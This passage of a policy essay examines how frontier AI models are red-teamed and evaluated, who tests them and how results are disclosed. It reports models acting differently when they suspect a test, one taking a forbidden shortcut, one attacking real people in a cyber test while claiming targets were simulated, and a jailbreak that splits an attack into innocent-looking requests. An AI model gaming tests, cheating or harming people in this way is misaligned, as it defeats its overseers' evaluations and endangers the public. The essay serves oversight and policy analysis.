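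A list or a number of hours is a poor measure of attacker strength. In the same response to NIST, Ee and colleagues proposed that guidelines cover "adversary simulation", in which a red team realistically plays an opponent with money, patience and a definite goal. In cybersecurity, such exercises can last weeks or months. IAPS wanted NIST to recommend these exercises as good practice for catastrophic misuse risks, but doubted they would be worth the cost for smaller risks or accidents.

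Their example was a RAND exercise on biological attacks. Fourteen teams of three researchers planned attacks, each based on one of four scenarios. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, and others had only the internet. Eight specialists in biology and security then assessed the plans. The internet-only teams mattered as much as the others because they showed what a determined group could already do without a model. Ordinary red-teaming might show that a model will explain something dangerous, but it usually can't show whether the explanation would save an attacker any time.

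However, using stronger attackers means running fewer tests. Suppose five teams of experts each spend two months with a model and all fail. By the same reasoning as before, a sixth team could still have a 45 percent chance of success. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few tries, so this figure comes from solving the equation exactly.) Running 300 such teams is not feasible, so a developer would have to combine detailed evidence from a few serious attempts with broader, cheaper tests.

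The EU code adopts part of the IAPS idea, but still lets a company assume only weak attackers. A list of attackers that everyone must simulate might therefore be a more useful minimum than a list of prompts. It would go out of date more slowly, because the resources of a criminal gang or a hostile state change less from year to year than the wording of jailbreaks.

### When the model suspects a test

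All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Frontier models increasingly infer that they may be being tested. If a model behaves well because of that inference, 300 clean tries put an upper limit only on how often it misbehaves in tests. Another 3,000 clean tries would lower that limit but wouldn't show how the model behaves in real use.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic looked for cases where the suspicion affected behavior by examining the model's internal workings as well as its words, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of the company's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives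 little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for this effect.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

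A small experiment on another Anthropic model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took the forbidden shortcut 34 percent of the time. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may also be consistent with OpenAI's, because the added sentence hinted at what the test measured as well as revealing that it was a test.

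Test awareness can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, but a bad result deserves more weight than a good one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought that nothing was real. A developer that dismissed every bad result because the model knew it was a test would have ignored the warning signs for an attack on real people.

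Good results are harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they were more aware of being tested. Running the same simulation more times wouldn't settle the question, because the models would be expected to behave well in it under either explanation.

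Comparing tests with real use could help, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. The comparison requires seeing what models do in use, which may become harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A developer also cannot make the comparison until people are using the model, which is too late for the decision to release it. Until then, the developer has to assume that the gap will be similar to an earlier model's. If peralice's figures are right, that assumption could fail from one version to the next.

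## Who should do the testing, and how independent are they?

A developer controls most of the evidence about how its model behaves in training and in use, so outsiders need its cooperation to check its safety claims. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let small teams from other organisations work inside the company. Both companies describe these evaluators as independent, but critics object that the companies chose them and can remove parts of what they write. Both views are partly right, because a tester can be independent in some respects but not others.

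### Six parts of independence

Suppose the restaurant chain picks and pays a security firm to test its cooking assistant, gives it a login for two weeks and asks it to look for ways to extract the sauce recipe. The firm may do honest, skilful work and still learn nothing about how the assistant handles nut allergies, because the chain left them out of the scope. If the firm does find an unsafe recipe, its contract may stop it from telling anyone else, and the chain can launch the assistant anyway.

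A reader can therefore ask of any exercise who chose the testers, who paid them, what access and time they had, who set the scope, who could publish the results, and whether anyone had to act on them. The table gives the usual answers for five kinds of tester, though individual contracts vary. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who temporarily work inside the company with some of the access employees have.

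| | In-house team | Contracted outsiders | Embedded evaluators | Government testers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers? | Developer | Developer | Developer picks the organisation and may vet its staff | Agency | People volunteer, within the organiser's rules |
| Who pays? | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer, donors or both | Taxpayers | Organiser, through prizes, or nobody |
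| What access and time? | The most, all year round | Selected versions, often for days or weeks | Internal models, records and staff, for weeks or longer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Usually a finished product, for anything from an hour to months |
| Who sets the scope? | Developer | Developer, with suggestions from testers | Both, by negotiation | Agency, within the agreed access | Organiser |
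| Who may publish? | Developer | Testers, if the developer approves | Evaluators, after redactions | Agency, unless the results are secret | Depends on the rules |
| Must anyone act? | Only under company policy | Only under company policy | Only under company policy | Not if the testing is voluntary | No |

None of the five is independent in every row. The only criterion for independence in CISA's definition of red-teaming is whether the tester is a third party, so the restaurant chain's security firm and a government laboratory would be treated alike.

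### What in-house teams do better

In-house testers know the model and don't have to wait for a contract or a new login, so they can report a jailbreak to the engineers and test the fix within days. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal teams for the early stages of a campaign, to work out where outsiders should look, and for cases where legal problems or trade secrets make outside testing impractical.

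Internal testers face commercial pressure. The manager who reads their report may also have promised the release date, and testers who own shares in the company lose money if a delay lowers the share price. Even without this pressure, people who built a safeguard tend to test it in the ways they thought of when they built it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for inviting outsiders.

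### Outsiders on the developer's terms

When OpenAI runs an external red-teaming campaign, its own staff usually draw up the first list of areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model can probably do. The company then recruits specialists, academic groups or professional red-teamers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the recruits can add areas to the list, and in exploratory campaigns they often receive open-ended instructions. OpenAI also decides which version of the model they attack.

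Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. That seems right for a virologist with a university salary who has little to gain from the release. It is less convincing for the exercise as a whole, because OpenAI controls who takes part, what they see and, at first, what they look for. Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers with research or business interests get an early look at a model their competitors have not seen.

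The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 gave the company substantial control over what its assessors published. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and needed written approval before publishing. The contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI offered all its assessors money or free use of its models, and payment never depended on the results. Some assessors declined the money.

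METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss. METR disclosed that OpenAI, after reviewing the article, asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper. METR did so without changing its conclusions. The edit was minor, but under a right of approval OpenAI could have blocked the whole article.

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, brings in universities, researchers and regional experts to help identify emerging risks, according to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). A regional expert may recognise a threat or an insult that nobody at the company's headquarters would notice. Partners can supply that knowledge even if Microsoft selects and pays them, so the alliance can add expertise to the testing without making it more independent.

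### METR's staff at Anthropic

Most outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or insufficient. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Second, the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by attacking the model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, as an evaluation company, stands to gain from this conclusion, but the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 supports the first reason, because the problem arose well before the model was final.

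Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

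These terms followed a dispute over publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which could discourage other staff from speaking to them freely.

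Evidence of risk is often also a trade secret. METR found this when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

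In an earlier exercise, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The two exercises covered different subjects, so they don't prove that redactions are growing, but in October METR learned a great deal that its readers could not check.

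METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's judgement that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

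Anthropic has also engaged a much larger organisation, the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will red-team models and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole can easily survive losing one client, but its evaluation unit may depend on Anthropic financially if most of the unit's work comes from there.

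### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

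| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six staff, ongoing | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks and how it assesses them | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
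| What the company can keep out | Material in preset sensitive categories | Confidential information, including evidence; unconfirmed remarks by employees | Non-public information; all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What evaluators can disclose about this | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions or refusals limited their conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected conclusions |

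The most unusual rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish such a remark only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could perhaps establish this from the system's logs. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is hearing things that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI declines to confirm a remark, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

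Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the pilot's limits. The non-profit takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results on any such model, so its public report could omit the worst behaviour it finds. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

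METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far using reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

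OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In OpenAI's defence, no law forced it to admit anyone, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, and the company has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment in early 2027. A pilot is a sensible way to find out whether outsiders can work safely among trade secrets, but it does not fulfil Altman's promise, and OpenAI alone will decide how much access evaluators get next.

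### Government testers and the classified cyber test

Government testers don't need a developer's money and aren't chosen by the developer, but they do need access to its models. In August 2024, CAISI, under its earlier name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Anthropic describes continuing tests of its systems by CAISI and its British counterpart. A company can hire good hackers, but it can't easily learn which attacks a hostile state is preparing. Anthropic values what governments know about cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

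A developer can still refuse outside testing. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its then-latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The institute did test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline and that companies take part voluntarily. National security agencies set a classified threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks the developer to hand over such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted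 partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the director chose a bad threshold or the agency misread a result, no outside expert would be able to notice. The federation also objects that no public criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner, and wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write some.

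There are good reasons to keep this work in one place. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and a published threshold would help developers train models to score just below it. The federation's proposal would preserve the secrecy. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standard, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The federation responds to concerns about cost and delay by saying that these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

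The centres' contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but would find it harder to tell their funder that its standard was wrong. The order also deals only with cyber capability, so even a perfect version of this test wouldn't cover biological weapons.

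### The White House Accord and its auditors

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. The White House said on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time could start work a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

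It is unclear what qualifications, if any, the Accord requires of these auditors. The words "auditors or evaluators" could cover an accounting firm, a security company or a non-profit with a dozen staff. OpenAI presents its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible. If the pilots do meet those commitments, a six-week visit with a narrow scope may be enough to comply.

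Some published criteria exist outside the Accord. Anthropic expects its evaluators to be financially independent and to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Transluce will record its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026 with a framework that defines four levels of assurance. These levels could help readers tell a brief review from a deep one, since a company can currently call either an audit.

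Formal independence also doesn't guarantee competence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing. Her example was an agent, where good surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an auditor who tested only the models could rank them in the wrong order.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can yet audit whether humans could lose control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. AI auditors often have to form an opinion because they lack written rules like those that financial auditors can check accounts against. Cotra still wants third parties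 to do this work, but with the evidence public, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Anthropic's redactions make that harder.

### The reliance on a few small non-profits

The same organizations appear repeatedly as outside testers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the outside testers of its o3 model were the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. At the end of 2026, METR was working with Anthropic and OpenAI.

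In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The two organisations are also socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with employees of some of those companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work if it were subject to the rules for accountants.

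A small organisation is also an easier target for anyone who wants a developer's secrets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an access key for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Tests can also go wrong on outsiders' computers. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its models caused incidents during cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Irregular. The institute contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it.

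One reply is that few people can do this work, and most of them know each other. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company would leave testers with fewer conflicts of interest but less skill. Disclosing friendships seems better than excluding people for them, provided that evaluators with closer ties, such as a partner who works there or shares in the company, don't take part. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that METR has not stayed silent because of its ties, though one disagreement can't show whether it left anything out.

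Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But those examiners answer to a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't remove them. METR has only the right to publish. That gives it some leverage, because expelling an evaluator after a critical report would look terrible, but only as long as the company cares about its reputation. Anthropic set a target date of 15 December 2026 for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

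The shortage of evaluators may ease, since Accenture's money could pay to train many more, though it makes them no less dependent on developers. But some rules that companies want could make the shortage worse. One idea in the talks Reuters described was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would require more teams and make it harder for anyone to compare companies from the inside.

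Technology can replace some of the need for trust between developers and evaluators. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind researchers have described a test arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect it to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests. Keeping the prompts secret works well for a fixed set of questions but is little help to an evaluator who needs to read internal records or talk to engineers.

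### Who has to act on a bad result

An evaluator may be independent in every other respect and still have no power to stop a release. None of the company arrangements described here is known to give outsiders that power. Anthropic writes that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This is reasonable, since a developer should not be able to blame its evaluators for a disaster, but it also leaves the decision with the people who have most to lose from a delay.

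OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a partial exception, because it belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Kolter said the company had not resisted. The group welcomed this but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The group also sees the events around the Hugging Face break-in as one sign that the foundation may not be supervising the company independently enough.

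Giving Transluce's full findings to this committee is therefore more useful than giving them only to the project's managers. It would be more useful still if OpenAI had committed in advance to a response. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without waiting for a law, a developer could do part of this by publishing before each assessment which results would delay a release and who would decide. In Apollo's pilot, for example, OpenAI could state what it will do if Apollo finds that a model could plan to undermine its safeguards without anyone noticing.

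## What should be reported, and to whom?

A red team's records can contain the exact words that get past a model's safeguards. The developer's engineers need them to fix the flaw, but an attacker could use them too. An outsider can judge most of an exercise without seeing those words, from details such as which version the team attacked, for how long, and what it counted as success. Developers have often left such details out. When Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises in 2024, they found published examples of harmful behaviour for only three. Developers usually disclosed the cost of crowdworker testing but not of expert testing.

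### Four audiences

Suppose the bedtime-story jailbreak gets a nut recipe past the allergy filter on the restaurant chain's cooking assistant. The chain's engineers need the whole conversation, the settings and how many tries worked. A food safety regulator needs to know how serious the danger is and whether the fix works. Other companies that use the same model need enough detail to test their own products for the jailbreak. Customers need to know whether anyone has tested the allergy advice and what the results were.

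| Audience | What guidance or proposals ask for | What the audience usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | Full logs, steps to reproduce each flaw, and its severity | Most of this from in-house and contracted testers; from other outsiders, only if the company accepts reports |
| Governments | A full report to the AI Office under the EU code; mainly summaries in California | What the law or code requires, plus whatever the developer volunteers |
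| Other developers | A shared channel for flaws that affect several models | Often nothing, because the finder tells only one company |
| The public | Summaries of the risks and tests | A system card, in which the developer describes its own tests at release |

A government can act quickly on a report. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a single jailbreak technique led to the controls. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July.

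Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious such a technique was. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of four scores: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Reviewers may raise this level but not lower it. This rule would have helped in the Japanese worked example, where the red team's ratings fell without explanation after successful attacks.

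The rating also depends on its date. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would rate CJS-0. A report that gives a severity level without the date and the comparison tools could therefore mislead a reader a year later.

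### What a report needs

Most of the items below come from the question bank that Feffer and colleagues wrote for organisers. The number of attempts is an addition.

- **Model version.** The exact model the team attacked, since an update can remove a flaw or introduce one.
- **Safeguards.** Which filters and other protections were on.
- **Threat model.** Whom the testers imitated and what that attacker wanted.
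- **Testers and access.** Who they were, who paid them, and what they could see and use.
- **Time and attempts.** The hours they worked and the number of tries at each goal.
- **Scoring rule.** What counted as success, and who or what judged it.
- **Findings and severity.** Each distinct flaw, how often the attack worked and how much harm it could do.
- **Fixes and retests.** What the developer changed, and whether new versions of the attack still worked.
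- **Gaps.** The harms, languages and tools that the team left out, and why.

### One system card against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a fairly detailed recent example. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted users. Anthropic released their successors on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table covers only the card's account of attempts to jailbreak Fable 5.1 into helping with cyberattacks.

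| Item | Supplied? | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | The final version of Fable 5.1, unless the card specifies another |
| Safeguards | Yes | On for these tests; off for separate tests of what Mythos 5.1 can do |
| Threat model | Partly | Specific goals, such as ransomware and data theft, but not whose skill and budget the outside testers imitated |
| Testers and access | Partly | The names of three outside organisations, but not how many people took part or what they could see |
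| Time and attempts | Partly | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests for one firm; over 6,700 prompts but no hours for another |
| Scoring rule | Partly | Automatic checks in the internal test, but no definition of the "useful information" that one outside attacker sought |
| Findings and severity | Partly | An account of 11 possible breaks and a statement that no critical jailbreak is known, but no rating for each break |
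| Fixes and retests | No | A general aim of finding and patching jailbreaks, but no change that resulted from these tests |
| Gaps | Partly | Uses that the safeguards deliberately allow, and two internal tasks that Anthropic dropped because they broke, but no list of untested attacks |

The 11 possible breaks show why details matter. The testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It flagged 11 sessions, and Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the requests in all of them. In one session, the model found and patched the flaw. In the other ten, the testers split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and didn't tell the model the target. Four of those ten ended in a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

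On its own, the firm's finding of no universal jailbreak leaves out this way around the safeguards, and its count of 11 reported breaks makes them look weaker than they were. Anthropic deserves credit for including the story, but it was also judging its own testers' findings, and it decided that the safeguards had worked as intended, which left nothing to fix. It expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. It could have checked this by giving the second model the same four tasks alone, but the account mentions no such test.

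Readers also can't calculate a success rate from the figure of 6,500 requests, because Anthropic doesn't report how many separate attacks there were. Many of the requests presumably belonged to the same conversations.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included some information missing from Anthropic's account. It gives margins of error for tests with fixed jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. For attackers who adapt, it reports how results change as the number of attempts rises. In a separate prompt injection test by Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27 percent against the previous model. OpenAI also retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A dated change log records corrections to the card, including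 one to health scores from a misconfigured test.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the released product, whereas Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Comparing the two companies' jailbreak results would therefore mean comparing a model without its filters to a complete system. Both companies disclose which setup they tested, but a newspaper table of "jailbreak scores" could easily leave that out.

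Researchers have proposed standard formats to make such comparisons safer. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) offers a short summary format meant to make evaluations easier to reproduce and understand, and clearer about who is responsible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a larger system and applies it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. The system displays the same record differently to researchers and to other readers, and applying it exposed systematic gaps in what developers report. Both formats cover evaluations in general, and a benchmark score fits into a standard record more easily than ten conversations whose meaning is disputed.

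### Whether to publish the attacks

Publishing a jailbreak can help people who want to misuse a model. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, compares the problem to biology, where openly sharing research on dangerous agents can put everyone at risk. Software security, however, has long favoured disclosure, because once a flaw is public, defenders know what to repair and users can install the fix. Anthropic endorses that view for software flaws in the document that contains its jailbreak scale.

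The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because users can't install a fix for the model themselves and the developer may not have a complete one. An attack on a strong model often works on weaker ones too, as CAISI's researchers found with prompt injections. Some of those weaker models are open-weight, so nobody can fix every copy. A published attack could keep working on other models long after the company that received the report had blocked it.

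Secrecy makes claims hard to check, though. SecurityWeek reported that, soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disputed an allegation that someone had jailbroken the model with prompts. To settle such a dispute, an outsider needs to see the prompts and the model's answers, and to know what each side means by a jailbreak. A developer's claim that its safeguards withstood a thousand attacks is also hard to judge without seeing the attacks, which may have been weak.

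This disagreement is mostly about attack prompts and dangerous outputs, which only a small part of the checklist requires. Knowing that testers worked for 74 hours with the filters on would barely help an attacker. The list of gaps is an exception, since an attacker could exploit the fact that nobody had tested requests in Swahili. A developer could give that list to a government at once and publish it after closing the gaps. It has much less excuse for withholding the scoring rule or the number of attempts.

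### Ways to disclose part of the results

The most common compromise is to publish a summary of a fuller document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, is a redacted public version that discusses the scope of its redactions. Summaries are easy to produce and safe to publish, but readers have to trust whoever chose what to leave out.

Testers can also publish scores and keep the test itself private, which lets readers compare models but not examine the attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 17 benchmarks, partly to keep the questions out of models' training data. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

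FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI reliably jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since overtaken these four, but a price is a good measure to give the public because it is easy to understand and reveals nothing about the method.

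Controlled access goes further by letting vetted outsiders read the prompts and transcripts. METR's staff at Anthropic have this kind of access and can tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. How well this works depends on how well the outsiders are vetted and how free they are to disagree in public.

With delayed release, the developer publishes an attack after repairing the flaw or after an agreed period. A fixed date matters because a developer who waits for a perfect repair may never publish. The delay protects users of the repaired model but not users of weaker models that share the flaw, so the developers of those models need to know about it before publication.

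In March 2024, when NIST was still expected to write red-teaming standards, Lee proposed a system centred on confidential reports to a government. Companies would send a central body their red-team results and detailed logs of how they had reduced each harm. The body would compare reports on different models and build a scale of risk, based on how much more each model helped people do dangerous things than the internet alone did. Reporting would be mandatory for companies and voluntary for members of the public. The body would also oversee any necessary disclosure of national security threats.

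Lee based the duty to report on President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. The EU's AI Office now comes closest to a body that collects such reports, since signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send it detailed ones. But a confidential report helps only if someone competent reads it, and the European Commission, which the office is part of, has few evaluators.

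### Flaws that outsiders find

Ordinary software has an established procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for flaws that outsiders discover. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, and the two agree when to publish. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 29147, the vendor's part is to give people a way to report flaws, keep in touch with the finder, and publish an advisory that tells users what to do.

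*Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) says that organisations following ETSI's European baseline for AI security must publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy and have contingency plans for models that are hard to update. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and so gains from the disclosure requirement.

The software procedure fits AI imperfectly, partly because a model flaw often has no clear patch. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak behind the export controls with a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Poireault reports that it blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The underlying model may still respond when the classifier misses the technique, so the developer has to decide what failure rate is low enough, whereas a software vendor can publish an advisory when the fix is ready.

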